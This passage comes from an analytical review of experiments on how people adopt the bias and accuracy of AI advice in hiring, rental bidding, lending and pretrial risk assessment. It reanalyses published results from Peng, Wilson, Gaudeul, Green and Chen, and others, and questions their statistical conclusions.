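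Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted bag-of-words more because it is easier to understand. It adds up weights for single words, which is simpler than what a neural network does, so people may form a rough idea of how it works and follow it more readily, even when it is biased. The earlier research they cite supports this only indirectly. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe bag-of-words as useful where interpretability matters, but they studied models without human users, and they chose their neural network partly because it would also be easy to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that how well people understand when an AI errs depends on how simple and how random its errors are, but a simple model does not necessarily make simple errors.

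The most direct test among the cited works found, by contrast, that a model can be easier to understand without being more persuasive. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, and the model used either two features of the apartment or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were better than the others at guessing the model's output, but they did not follow it more closely. Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

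Peng and colleagues' participants had much less information, since they saw only an occupation or "Not Selected" beside each biography. The simplicity of bag-of-words could therefore have affected them only through its choices. People without advice agreed with both bag-of-words and the neural network about 56% of the time. If bag-of-words had picked biographies full of telltale words, so that its selections looked sensible at a glance, these people should have agreed with it more often than with the neural network.

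That near-tie also weakens another explanation, that people prefer advisers who make human mistakes. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, built decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Some failed on cases that people found hard, and others on cases that people found easy. In the main experiment, 596 participants predicted rearrest, romantic interest after a speed date, or whether a face belonged to someone over 21. They accepted 43% of the advice that opposed their own predictions when it came from the aids with human-like errors, and 26% when it came from the aids with the opposite pattern. This gap resembles the one between the two hiring models, but participants' predictions before seeing any advice had matched those of the human-like aids 74% of the time and those of the others 43% of the time. The hiring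 experiment had no comparable difference. Without advice, participants made the same mistake on about 46% of the biographies that bag-of-words got wrong and 45% of those that the network got wrong.

The result could also come from differences between the workers, since the paper does not describe assigning them to groups at random. If the workers who saw the bag-of-words model's recommendations happened to be more compliant, they would have followed any model more, and the same result would have appeared on all six tasks.

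### Did people take on more of the bias than of the accuracy?

Whatever the reason, people copied bag-of-words more than the neural network, and a model that people copy more should pass on more of both its accuracy and its gap. The mixing benchmark accounts for this. For surgeons, people's accuracy rose from 61% to 74% with bag-of-words recommendations. The model's own accuracy was 82%, so they gained 13 of the 21 points that had separated them from the model, a copying share of about 0.62. Their gap moved from −6 points to −16, the same as the model's, which is a share of 1.0. Peng and colleagues chose this case as their illustration, and taken alone it supports the strong claim that people take on a greater share of a model's bias than of its accuracy.

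The reverse is true for paralegals. The copying share calculated from accuracy is about 0.56, but the share calculated from the gap is only 0.43, because the gap moved 6 of the 14 points from people's own figure to the model's. Across all six tasks with bag-of-words, the share from the gap is higher than the share from accuracy for surgeons, physicians and professors, and lower for attorneys, paralegals and teachers.

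Many of these shares have small denominators, so the next table shows the gap, in percentage points, predicted from the copying share for accuracy.

| Task | Neural network: copying share | Predicted gap | Observed gap | Bag-of-words: copying share | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 0.32 | −3 | −3 | 0.56 | −4 | −3 |
| Paralegals | 0.30 | 10 | 3 | 0.56 | 17 | 15 |
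| Physicians | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 | 6 |
| Surgeons | 0.25 | −6 | −3 | 0.62 | −12 | −16 |
| Professors | 0.42 | −1 | −3 | 0.57 | −3 | −3 |
| Teachers | 0.24 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 | 6 | 7 |

The benchmark predicts the bag-of-words results well, to within two points for four of the six gaps. Copying a biased model 62% of the time, as these users did, would produce most of the surgeon gap. The larger errors are mostly with the neural network, whose users had smaller gaps than predicted for paralegals and teachers. The apparent disappearance of bias with the network is the result most likely to need a special explanation.

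Pooling the tasks gives a steadier estimate of how much bias people copy. The estimate comes from comparing, across tasks, the distance between people's own gap and the model's with how far people's gap moved once they had the model's advice. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 0.66 for bag-of-words and 0.44 for the neural network, while the average copying shares for accuracy are 0.55 and 0.30. Bias seems to transfer more than accuracy with both models, but the standard errors of the slopes, about 0.2 and 0.3, are larger than the differences. The method also slightly overstates the transfer of bias. The gap of people working alone enters both distances, so any chance error in it makes them look more alike and pushes the slope towards 1. A rough correction lowers the slopes to about 0.6 for bag-of-words, just above the figure for accuracy, and 0.2 for the neural network, below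 it.

### How much could be chance

With 200 slates per task, each gap has a standard error of a little over three points. The random recommender cannot favour either sex, so its gaps are all noise and provide a check on this figure. They range from −4 to +4. All twelve predictions in the last table are off by less than two standard errors, once the uncertainty in people's own gap is included.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the gap in each arm differed from zero, but their conclusions are about differences between arms. A gap can be significant in one arm and not in another even if it hardly changed. For paralegals, the gap was a significant 9 points when people decided alone and a nonsignificant 7 points when they had random advice, which doesn't show that random advice corrected the bias. The difference between two arms has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the neural network's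 reductions of 6 points for paralegals and 8 for teachers are both within the range of chance.

The surgeon gap was −6 points for people alone, −13 with random advice and −16 with bag-of-words. The 10-point difference between bag-of-words and people alone is just over two standard errors. But the gap was nearly as large with random advice, which has no real gap of its own, so the result is weak evidence that bag-of-words induced the bias. A likely explanation is that people's own gap for surgeons was larger than the measured −6. If it was about −10, midway between the human-only and random-advice figures, the benchmark would predict about −14 with bag-of-words, and the measured gap would exceed that prediction by only two points.

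Comparing the two trained models directly gives stronger evidence. Their users' gaps differ by 13 points for surgeons and 12 for paralegals, both more than two and a half standard errors. These are the largest differences among the six tasks, so they probably overstate the effect. These are also the two tasks where bag-of-words had a much larger gap than the other model, which fits the weak claim that more biased advice leads to more biased decisions. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from that bias, because people also followed bag-of-words more, and the two models differed in their mistakes and sometimes in their accuracy.

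The evidence for a difference in accuracy between the two groups of users is much stronger. The difference averages almost six points over the six tasks, several times what chance would produce if the decisions were independent. But if some workers completed many slates, their habits would strongly affect the results, and all of these standard errors would be too small.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of slates. It describes 200 for each of six tasks, which makes 1,200 per arm, but elsewhere gives 1,600 per arm. The total of 38,400 judgements fits the smaller number, since it equals 1,200 slates times eight biographies times four arms. The 1,600 may be the number of biographies per task, 200 times eight. If there were 1,600 slates per arm, the standard errors would be about an eighth smaller, but the doubtful comparisons would remain doubtful.

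The raw judgements from Microsoft's *Hybrid Hiring* (2022) are public and could settle several of these points. Microsoft's download page has a version dated July 2024, but no one appears to have published a reanalysis or repeated the experiment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares human, AI and combined recruiting at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, but it studies a different kind of task and does not assign jobs to conditions at random. The surgeon result, on which much of the case for induced bias depends, still comes from a single set of 200 slates.

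## Experiments that change the bias of the advice

Peng and colleagues' two trained models had different gaps, but they also made different mistakes and influenced people to different degrees. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by setting the bias of the advice themselves. Changing only the bias has proved difficult, though, because changing a model's bias usually changes its accuracy too.

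### A choice between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, avoided the difficulty by making the candidates equally good. They recruited 575 people online in the United States and kept the data from 528. Participants had four minutes to pick three people to interview from each slate of five résumés. On every slate, two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was unqualified. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled race, and all the names were men's. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status jobs such as construction manager, with average pay above $110,000. The others, such as usher and housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

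Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick either both white candidates and one non-white candidate, or one white candidate and both non-white candidates. Wilson and colleagues recorded which group had the majority.

The researchers also simulated the AI's recommendations. Neutral advice recommended one white candidate and one from the other group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, they had three language models rank such résumés, then made the simulated advice favour white candidates as often as the models did. A mirror-image version favoured the other group equally often. Each participant judged one slate without advice, then three with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice, in random order. After exclusions, 1,526 slates remained. The table gives the percentage on which white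 candidates had the majority.

| Advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| Neutral | 50 | 48.8 | 50 | 53.7 |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
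| Severe, for white candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |

People followed the advice in both directions. Their decisions differed significantly from it only when the bias was severe, and even then not by much. At the moderate levels, their decisions closely matched the advice, but this estimate is imprecise. At most about 130 people judged each of those combinations of advice and job status, so the margin of error is at least seven points either way.

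The 90% figure is the share of slates on which participants favoured white candidates, by picking both of them and one of the other two. At that rate, they selected 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, a gap of 40 points. Always picking both recommended candidates would have produced a gap of 50 points, the largest the task allows, so the participants' gap was about four-fifths of the maximum.

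Following the advice did not make participants' choices less accurate. Forty raters had judged the work histories beforehand, and Wilson and colleagues used the four with the most similar ratings for each occupation, so participants selected qualified people whichever group they favoured. The experiment therefore measures only bias transfer. It cannot show whether bias passes on more readily than accuracy, because the advice could not improve accuracy. It also measures bias transfer where one would expect it to be high. Someone who sees little difference between four résumés has no strong opinion for the advice to overcome, whereas a recruiter who thought an unrecommended candidate clearly better would have a reason to resist.

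Wilson and colleagues dropped the 15% of slates on which participants had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and this may have made people look slightly more obedient to the AI than they were. A careless participant who ignores the advice and picks three of the five candidates at random will include the unqualified one 60% of the time, compared with about 33% for one who takes both recommended candidates and adds another at random. The rule therefore removes a larger share of the careless slates that ignored the advice than of those that followed it.

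Half the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and half took it afterwards. The test measured how closely they associated race with social status by timing how quickly they sorted words and pictures. People who chose candidates first favoured white candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Taking the test first shrank or reversed that difference. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13%. For Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where the preference for them fell by about as much.

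This interaction between job status and the order of the tasks was significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. The analysis found no significant effect of taking the test on how strongly people responded to the advice, so the results give little support to Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that such tests could make people more resilient to biased AI. Taking the test seems to have changed the part of the gap that came from people themselves, while the part that came from the model stayed about the same. People's scores on the test also did not predict their choices.

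### How the simulated bias compares with today's models

The moderate level of bias came from language models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer models are often biased in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked models whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later with complete results either favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, or had no clear gap. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 language models and found an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled ones.

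For high-status jobs, then, the advice against white candidates may now be the more realistic half of Wilson and colleagues' experiment, at least in direction. The size of the bias is harder to judge because the measures differ. A gap of two to six points in yes-or-no answers is much smaller than the simulated bias, but Wilson and colleagues measured who reached the top 10% of a ranking. When many applicants are nearly equal, a small, consistent difference in scores can decide most of the top places.

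These audits measure the models' recommendations, not what recruiters do after reading them. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that people would follow biased recommendations in either direction, so if the gap in the recommendations reversed, the gap in people's decisions could reverse too.

### Professionals who barely followed the advice

A larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used working professionals and found a much weaker response. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return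 or keep money lent to them. The human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, which used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The rest had a "generic" AI, which also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

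Neither AI had much influence. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the rival's, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

The direction of gender discrimination still changed. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men, although 51% had said they preferred male applicants. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

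A hypothetical example shows how weak adherence can have this effect. Suppose professionals choose the woman in 51% of mixed pairs when they have no advice, and a recommendation raises either applicant's chance by five points. If the AI recommends the man in 80% of the pairs, men gain five points in those pairs and lose five in the rest, a net gain of three. The professionals now choose the woman in 48% of pairs. Their preference has reversed because it was small to begin with, even though they gave the advice very little weight. A reversal is therefore a poor measure of how strongly bias passes from the advice into decisions.

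These professionals may have taken on the AI's accuracy as well as its bias. A slight improvement in picking the better applicant would be hard to see in earnings because applicants' performance varies so much, while a slight change in how often people choose men or women is easier to detect when hundreds of them each make 12 choices.

The fair AI was also less accurate than the generic AI, which complicates the comparison between them. Its accuracy was 0.845 in both banking and hiring, while the generic AI's was 0.917 in banking and 0.913 in hiring. The fair AI lacked two pieces of information that helped predict performance in this sample. Gaudeul and colleagues calculated these figures by cross-validation, without a separate test set, so both AIs may have been less accurate on new applicants.

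The researchers also told people which AI they had, warning users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and assuring users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. Equal adherence could mean that people did not care about the difference, or that opposing reactions cancelled out, with some people preferring the AI described as fair and others the one that used more information.

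Separating the effect of how an AI is described from the effect of its advice would require changing one while holding the other fixed. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, with 48 non-experts who made parole decisions. They balanced the AI's recommendations and randomly generated displays that presented the AI as having low or high ethnic bias. This design can isolate the effect of being warned about bias, but not the effect of biased advice.

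### Rental bids and loans

*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) compared two levels of AI bias without telling people which level their AI had. Workers on Mechanical Turk acted as travel agents bidding for a night's stay in New York. They saw each property's details, including the host's race, and had a budget of $200 or $250. If a bid met the host's hidden asking price, the agent earned half of the remaining budget, so the best bid was just above the asking price. Some of the workers had an AI to help them predict that price.

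The asking prices were real Airbnb prices. Among listings matched on size, location and reviews, Black hosts charged an average of $134.60 and white hosts $161.80. Wang and colleagues trained one AI with no limit on how much its predictions could differ by race and another with a very tight limit.

The measure of bias was each worker's average bid to Black hosts minus their average bid to white hosts, as a share of the budget. The median difference was −0.4% with the low-bias AI and −8.2% with the high-bias AI, or about $1 and $16 less for Black hosts on a budget of $200. In a direct comparison, workers read that two hosts were of different races, then bid on the hosts' very similar listings one after the other. The difference was −0.8% with the low-bias AI and −3.2% with the high-bias AI. Workers without AI were relatively unbiased, and those with the high-bias AI were less biased than the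 AI itself.

More biased advice led to more unequal bids, as the weak version of the claim about bias predicts. But this gap is in average prices and doesn't directly measure who suffered more errors. Because Black hosts asked for less, an AI allowed to reflect race could have predicted prices more accurately than one that was not. A lower bid to a Black host may therefore have been more profitable, so it is hard to say whether workers were adopting the AI's bias or its accuracy.

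Wang and colleagues also calculated how far the AI moved people's bids from the average bid of workers without AI, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means complete adoption of the AI's prediction. When the AI predicted a lower price than people would have bid alone, the high-bias AI influenced bids to Black hosts more than bids to white hosts, by a median of 0.09, while the low-bias AI influenced both almost equally. When the AI predicted a higher price, the low-bias AI influenced bids to Black hosts more, by 0.17, while the high-bias AI influenced both equally.

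The researchers conclude that people responded to the AI differently depending on the host's race. They may be right, but the advice also differed. The high-bias AI pushed prices for Black hosts further down, and people may weigh advice differently when it is far from what they would have bid, whoever the host is. The measure is also unstable when the AI's prediction is close to what people would have bid anyway.

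After ten bids with the AI's predictions, the workers made ten more without them. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in these later bids, and so no carry-over from the biased advice. They point out that the workers got no feedback on their bids and had seen only ten predictions, perhaps too few to learn from.

Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, gave people more practice and feedback. Sixty-three business students each judged 100 past loan applications over ten rounds. They made a first decision, saw the AI's prediction, made a final decision, and learned how the loans had turned out. To keep prejudice out of the decisions, the researchers divided the applicants at random into two groups called Purple and Orange, each with 25 good loans and 25 bad ones.

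The unbiased AI was wrong about 20% of the good loans and 20% of the bad loans in each group. The biased AI wrongly rejected 60% of the good Purple loans and wrongly approved 60% of the bad Orange loans, and it was wrong about 20% of the other loans. Its overall accuracy was 60%, compared with 80% for the unbiased AI. The averages that Luong and colleagues report can be used to estimate roughly how much of the AI's bias and accuracy passed into human decisions.

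| Measure | Change in the AI, in points | Change in students' decisions, in points | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −20 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Gap in good loans rejected | +40 | +8 | 0.20 |
| Gap in bad loans approved | +40 | +10 | 0.26 |

Students passed on about a quarter of the change in the AI's accuracy and a similar share of the change in its gaps. This is only weak evidence against the strong version of the claim, that people take on a greater share of a model's bias than of its accuracy, because the design made the two shares likely to agree. The same 20 extra mistakes lowered the AI's accuracy and created its gaps, so a student who accepted a quarter of those mistakes, and was otherwise unaffected, would show a transfer of 0.25 on every line of the table.

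The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.08 for the two gaps, even if one treats each student's ten rounds as independent. Only about half of the eight-point change in wrongful rejections came from Purple applicants. The rest came from fewer wrongful rejections of Orange applicants, even though the two AIs rejected equally many good loans in that group. That could be chance, or the students with the less reliable AI may have become more sceptical of all its rejections.

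Luong and colleagues report that students learned to correct the biased AI. Students made less profit than the AI alone in the first five rounds and more in the last five, and those who had the biased AI improved more. But profit varied greatly from round to round because the loans differed. If the AI's most costly mistakes fell in the later rounds, students would have seemed to improve relative to it even if they had learned nothing.

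### Why professionals and online workers may differ

Online participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment almost always followed the advice, while Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals were hardly influenced by it. Professional judgement may explain the difference, but news coverage has sometimes misdescribed who took part. The headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, calls the participants recruiters when they were members of the public, and its figure applies only to severely biased advice.

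Differences between the tasks could explain much of the contrast. Wilson and colleagues' participants received a flat $8.65 and chose among equally good candidates under time pressure, so they had little reason to disagree with the AI. The professionals' pay depended on their choices. They had more grounds for disagreement because the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and they saw the AI's grade for each characteristic.

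Effort may matter too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra work. People paid a fixed fee for an online task have a particular incentive to save effort, though busy recruiters also have reasons to.

Professionals also have ideas about what their job requires. In interviews after the experiment, participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, and they doubted it could rate an interview. These views would make them less inclined to follow any AI advice. But they also saw themselves as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A professional with that attitude might follow biased advice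 quite closely if it matched what the company seemed to want.

Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed people's response to the advice, although few of their participants were probably full-time recruiters. None of these experiments tested professionals and members of the public on the same task, so the effect of expertise remains unknown.

### Why a gap is hard to notice

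European law relies on people to catch discriminatory recommendations, but a gap between groups shows up only in a large tally. The earlier model, for example, recommends 70% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men. A recruiter would need to know who was qualified and tally about 150 qualified women and 150 qualified men before the ten-point gap was twice its standard error.

A single slate of recommendations is weak evidence of bias, even when the bias is extreme. Each participant in Wilson and colleagues' study saw only one slate. The severely biased AI recommended two people from the same group, but an AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would also do so a third of the time. No participant could see the moderate bias, because the 74% rate existed only across participants.

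Luong and colleagues' students had a much better chance of noticing the bias. They saw 100 recommendations, learned how every loan had turned out, and could tell the groups apart by colour. The AI's gaps between groups were 40 points. Afterwards, students rated whether the AI they had used treated all applicants equally. The biased AI scored 4.8 out of 7 and the unbiased one 5.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). However, trust in the biased AI was 15% lower. Luong and colleagues take this as a sign that students detected the bias implicitly. A simpler explanation is that students noticed the AI's mistakes, since the screen showed them after every round how often it had been right.

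Among another nine students who had the biased AI and more time for each round, the fairness rating was 4.1. Nine students are too few to show that more time helps, but the idea is plausible because comparing groups takes work beyond judging each loan.

People seem to use errors as evidence of bias even when they can see stronger evidence. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), laypeople looked at the faces used to train an AI to recognise emotions. All the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. Penn State reports that most participants did not notice the pattern unless they belonged to the group that the data portrayed negatively. Participants judged whether the AI was racially biased mainly from its performance. Such users would have little warning of bias in an AI whose errors are rare or hard to recognise.

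People may be less influenced by biased advice when they notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with German and Turkish applicants, in which people relied less on recommendations that they recognised as biased. In their own data, participants who called the AI's advice unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against those stereotypes. HR Dive reports Wilson's summary that people accept an AI's bias unless it is obvious. The analysis was exploratory, though, and participants rated the advice after using it, so some may have called it unimportant because they had not followed it.

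The Joint Research Centre's experiment is the best evidence that noticing an AI's bias is not enough to stop people from following it. Users of the generic AI had read a warning that it could lead them to discriminate, and in every pair of applicants they could see the grades it gave for gender and nationality. They still followed it as much as others followed the fair AI, and their choices shifted against women. Some may have thought gender was a legitimate guide to performance, and in that sample it did improve the AI's predictions.

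Advice from current language models can be harder to check, because it often goes straight to the person it disadvantages. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing only whether the candidate had a woman's or a man's name and pronouns. Across 80,000 queries, the models recommended higher target salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). They also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher priority for men.

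Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow this advice. A woman who receives it sees a reasonable salary and a sensible list of priorities, but not the advice a man would get. Although she could ask again under a man's name, a single pair of answers might differ by chance.

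## When people treat the same advice differently for different groups

A recruiter who selects women less often than men with the same recommendation can create a gap between women and men even when the model's recommendations have none. This adds to any gap that comes from following the model.

Such differences may arise because the recruiter favoured men before seeing any advice, or because the advice moves the recruiter's judgement further for one group than for the other, which is unequal following. Unequal overriding, where the recruiter rejects the same recommendation more often for one group, is easier to observe but harder to interpret. A recruiter who gives the model the same weight for everyone but starts with a lower opinion of women will reject more of the recommendations in women's favour. Researchers can only tell whether this happened by looking at decisions made without the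 advice.

### Preferences that a balanced list does not remove

People can be biased even without advice. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng and colleagues asked people which candidates they would recommend for a job, and varied the share of women on the list. Balancing the list corrected the gender bias in some occupations where one sex is much rarer, but in others people kept their preference whatever the mix.

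Nobody in that experiment received a recommendation about a particular candidate, so its results are evidence only of people's own bias. They help explain why people working alone in the 2022 experiment had gaps for paralegals and teachers even though every slate was balanced. An employer whose software produces balanced shortlists may find similar gaps.

### A risk score that left out race

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, compared decisions with and without advice. They built a risk score from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, about 30% of whom broke the terms of release by being rearrested or missing a hearing. The score used age, type of offence, and past arrests, convictions and missed hearings, but not race or gender. It was about as accurate as the scores that courts use, rating a defendant who broke the terms of release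 as riskier than one who did not about 67% of the time.

In June 2018, 554 workers on Mechanical Turk each read 25 defendants' profiles, which included race, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen randomly assigned the workers to see the score or not, and paid more for better estimates. Because both groups judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could calculate how far the score moved the average estimate for each defendant. The average shift was 0.61 on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the experiment with rental bids.

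| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a score lower than people's own average estimate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Influence of a score higher than people's own average estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average increase in estimated risk from such a higher score, in points | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Estimates above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Estimates equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
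| Estimates below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

The evidence that people followed the score unequally is that its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants (0.68 against 0.54, p = 0.02, 95% confidence interval for the difference 0.02 to 0.25). Race still predicted the score's influence after Green and Chen allowed for the defendants' offences and records. The difference in estimated risk is 1.2 percentage points, which is not quite significant when each defendant counts once (p = 0.076). It is significant when every estimate counts separately (p = 0.003), but the estimates are not independent because each worker made 25 of them.

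The difference also appeared only among defendants whose score was about ten points above people's own average. The influence measure is very sensitive at that distance, because one extra point of movement raises it by 0.1. The result is therefore suggestive at best.

Green and Chen also found that participants were 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants. People could override the score unequally like this even if they used it the same way for everyone. Suppose the score is 30%, and someone gives it a weight of 0.6 and their own guess a weight of 0.4. If they would have guessed 40% alone, their final estimate is 34%, and if they would have guessed 20%, it is 26%. When their higher guesses are more often about Black defendants, they will also go above the score more often for Black defendants.

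The researchers' own regression supports the same conclusion. Race no longer predicted departures from the score once they controlled for a defendant's record and other characteristics. Participants went higher than the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed hearings, all of which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included these factors, so participants seem to have counted them twice, like the recruiter who penalises a career break that has already lowered the model's score.

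False positives provide a further check. Using a 50% threshold, people who saw the score wrongly predicted trouble for 18.3% of the Black defendants who kept to their terms and 9.0% of the white defendants who did. This 9.3-point gap is large, but it is almost exactly what the mixing benchmark predicts. With the score, people's false positive rate was 39.3% of the way from the unaided rate to the score's own rate for Black defendants, and 39.5% of the way for white defendants. These copying shares are practically equal, so the gap must come from the score and people's own judgement rather than from unequal use of the advice.

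Participants could not have been relying on a good sense of how fair the score was. Their fairness ratings were not significantly related to how the score's false positive rates differed by race among the defendants they had seen.

A score might also change how much weight people give to risk relative to a defendant's freedom or other aims. Green and Chen (2020) examined this possibility in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of their experiments on pretrial release and lending, reports that participants became more averse to risk. A group with higher scores would then lose more, even if people treated equal scores equally.

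### Advice that fits a stereotype

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the idea of selective adherence and tested it in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

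In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the human expert. The second, with 904, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this selective adherence did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed no selective adherence.

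Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results to police childcare benefits. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and civil servants may have differed from the public even without the scandal. The sample was 50% larger than the one that produced the positive result, so too small a sample is unlikely to explain the null result.

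Even the positive result may show less than the term "selective adherence" implies. The experiment compared ethnic backgrounds and sources of advice, but its finding on adherence was not based on a comparison with people who received no advice. A participant who would have judged the minority teacher harshly without advice would therefore look like someone who followed the prediction selectively. The safest reading is that participants agreed with the advice at different rates for different groups, and their own bias could account for much of the difference.

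People also have a more general habit of accepting advice they already agree with. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system, and trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust. The experiment did not test differences between groups, and officers who agreed with a recommendation were not necessarily influenced by it. Still, it suggests that an officer with a prejudice would often keep it when a fair system recommended otherwise.

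Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, used biased advice. They asked 260 German-speaking people, most of whom had no experience in human resources, to assess applicants for a manager's job and a software developer's job. For each job, participants saw eight men, each with a score from 0 to 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm. Two of the men had Turkish names and matching photographs, and each had an equally qualified German counterpart.

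Half of the participants saw nearly equal scores within each pair, while the other half, in the biased condition, saw the Turkish applicant score ten points lower. Participants could change any score with a slider. They then saw two finalists, whom the researchers had chosen in advance. In the biased condition, neither finalist was ever Turkish.

Of the 130 people who saw biased scores, 54 later said that the algorithm had favoured Germans, so 58% did not report the bias. But 15 of the 130 people who saw unbiased scores said the same. If a similar share of the first group would have said so even without any bias, only about a third of the people who saw biased scores detected the bias itself.

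Participants still corrected some of the bias. On average across the two German–Turkish pairs and the two jobs, those given biased scores narrowed the difference within a pair by 5.9 points, while those given unbiased scores moved it 1.7 points in the Turkish applicants' favour. The extra correction was therefore about four of the ten points, a bias transfer of roughly 0.6. People who noticed the bias were more often dissatisfied with the finalists, but they had not changed the scores more than people who missed it. Some participants may have made adjustments only because the scores looked wrong for the applicant's experience.

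The test of selective adherence itself is much weaker. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach measured attitudes to Turkish people in three ways and, for each of two jobs, correlated each measure with the total size of a participant's corrections. One of the six correlations was significant (r = −0.156, p = 0.012). They interpret it as showing that people with warmer feelings towards Turkish people relied less on the algorithm. With six tests, one such result is not surprising. The total also includes every change to every applicant's score, upwards or downwards, so it cannot be used to identify the participants who left the Turkish applicants' low scores unchanged.

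The p-value is consistent with a sample of all 260 participants, half of whom had seen unbiased scores. So is the p-value for the finding that people with more negative feelings were less likely to report a bias (r = 0.183, p = 0.003). Participants who had seen unbiased scores were right to report no bias. The experiment gives good evidence that people partly correct biased scores, but almost no evidence that prejudice determines who corrects them.

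### The same recommendation before different judges

Courts provide far larger samples, and their decisions have real consequences for defendants. In Kentucky, judges heard whether a risk score placed a defendant at low, moderate or high risk (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). A law of June 2011 then recommended that judges set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which covered about 90% of cases. Before the law, judges had made this lenient decision in only 32% of those cases.

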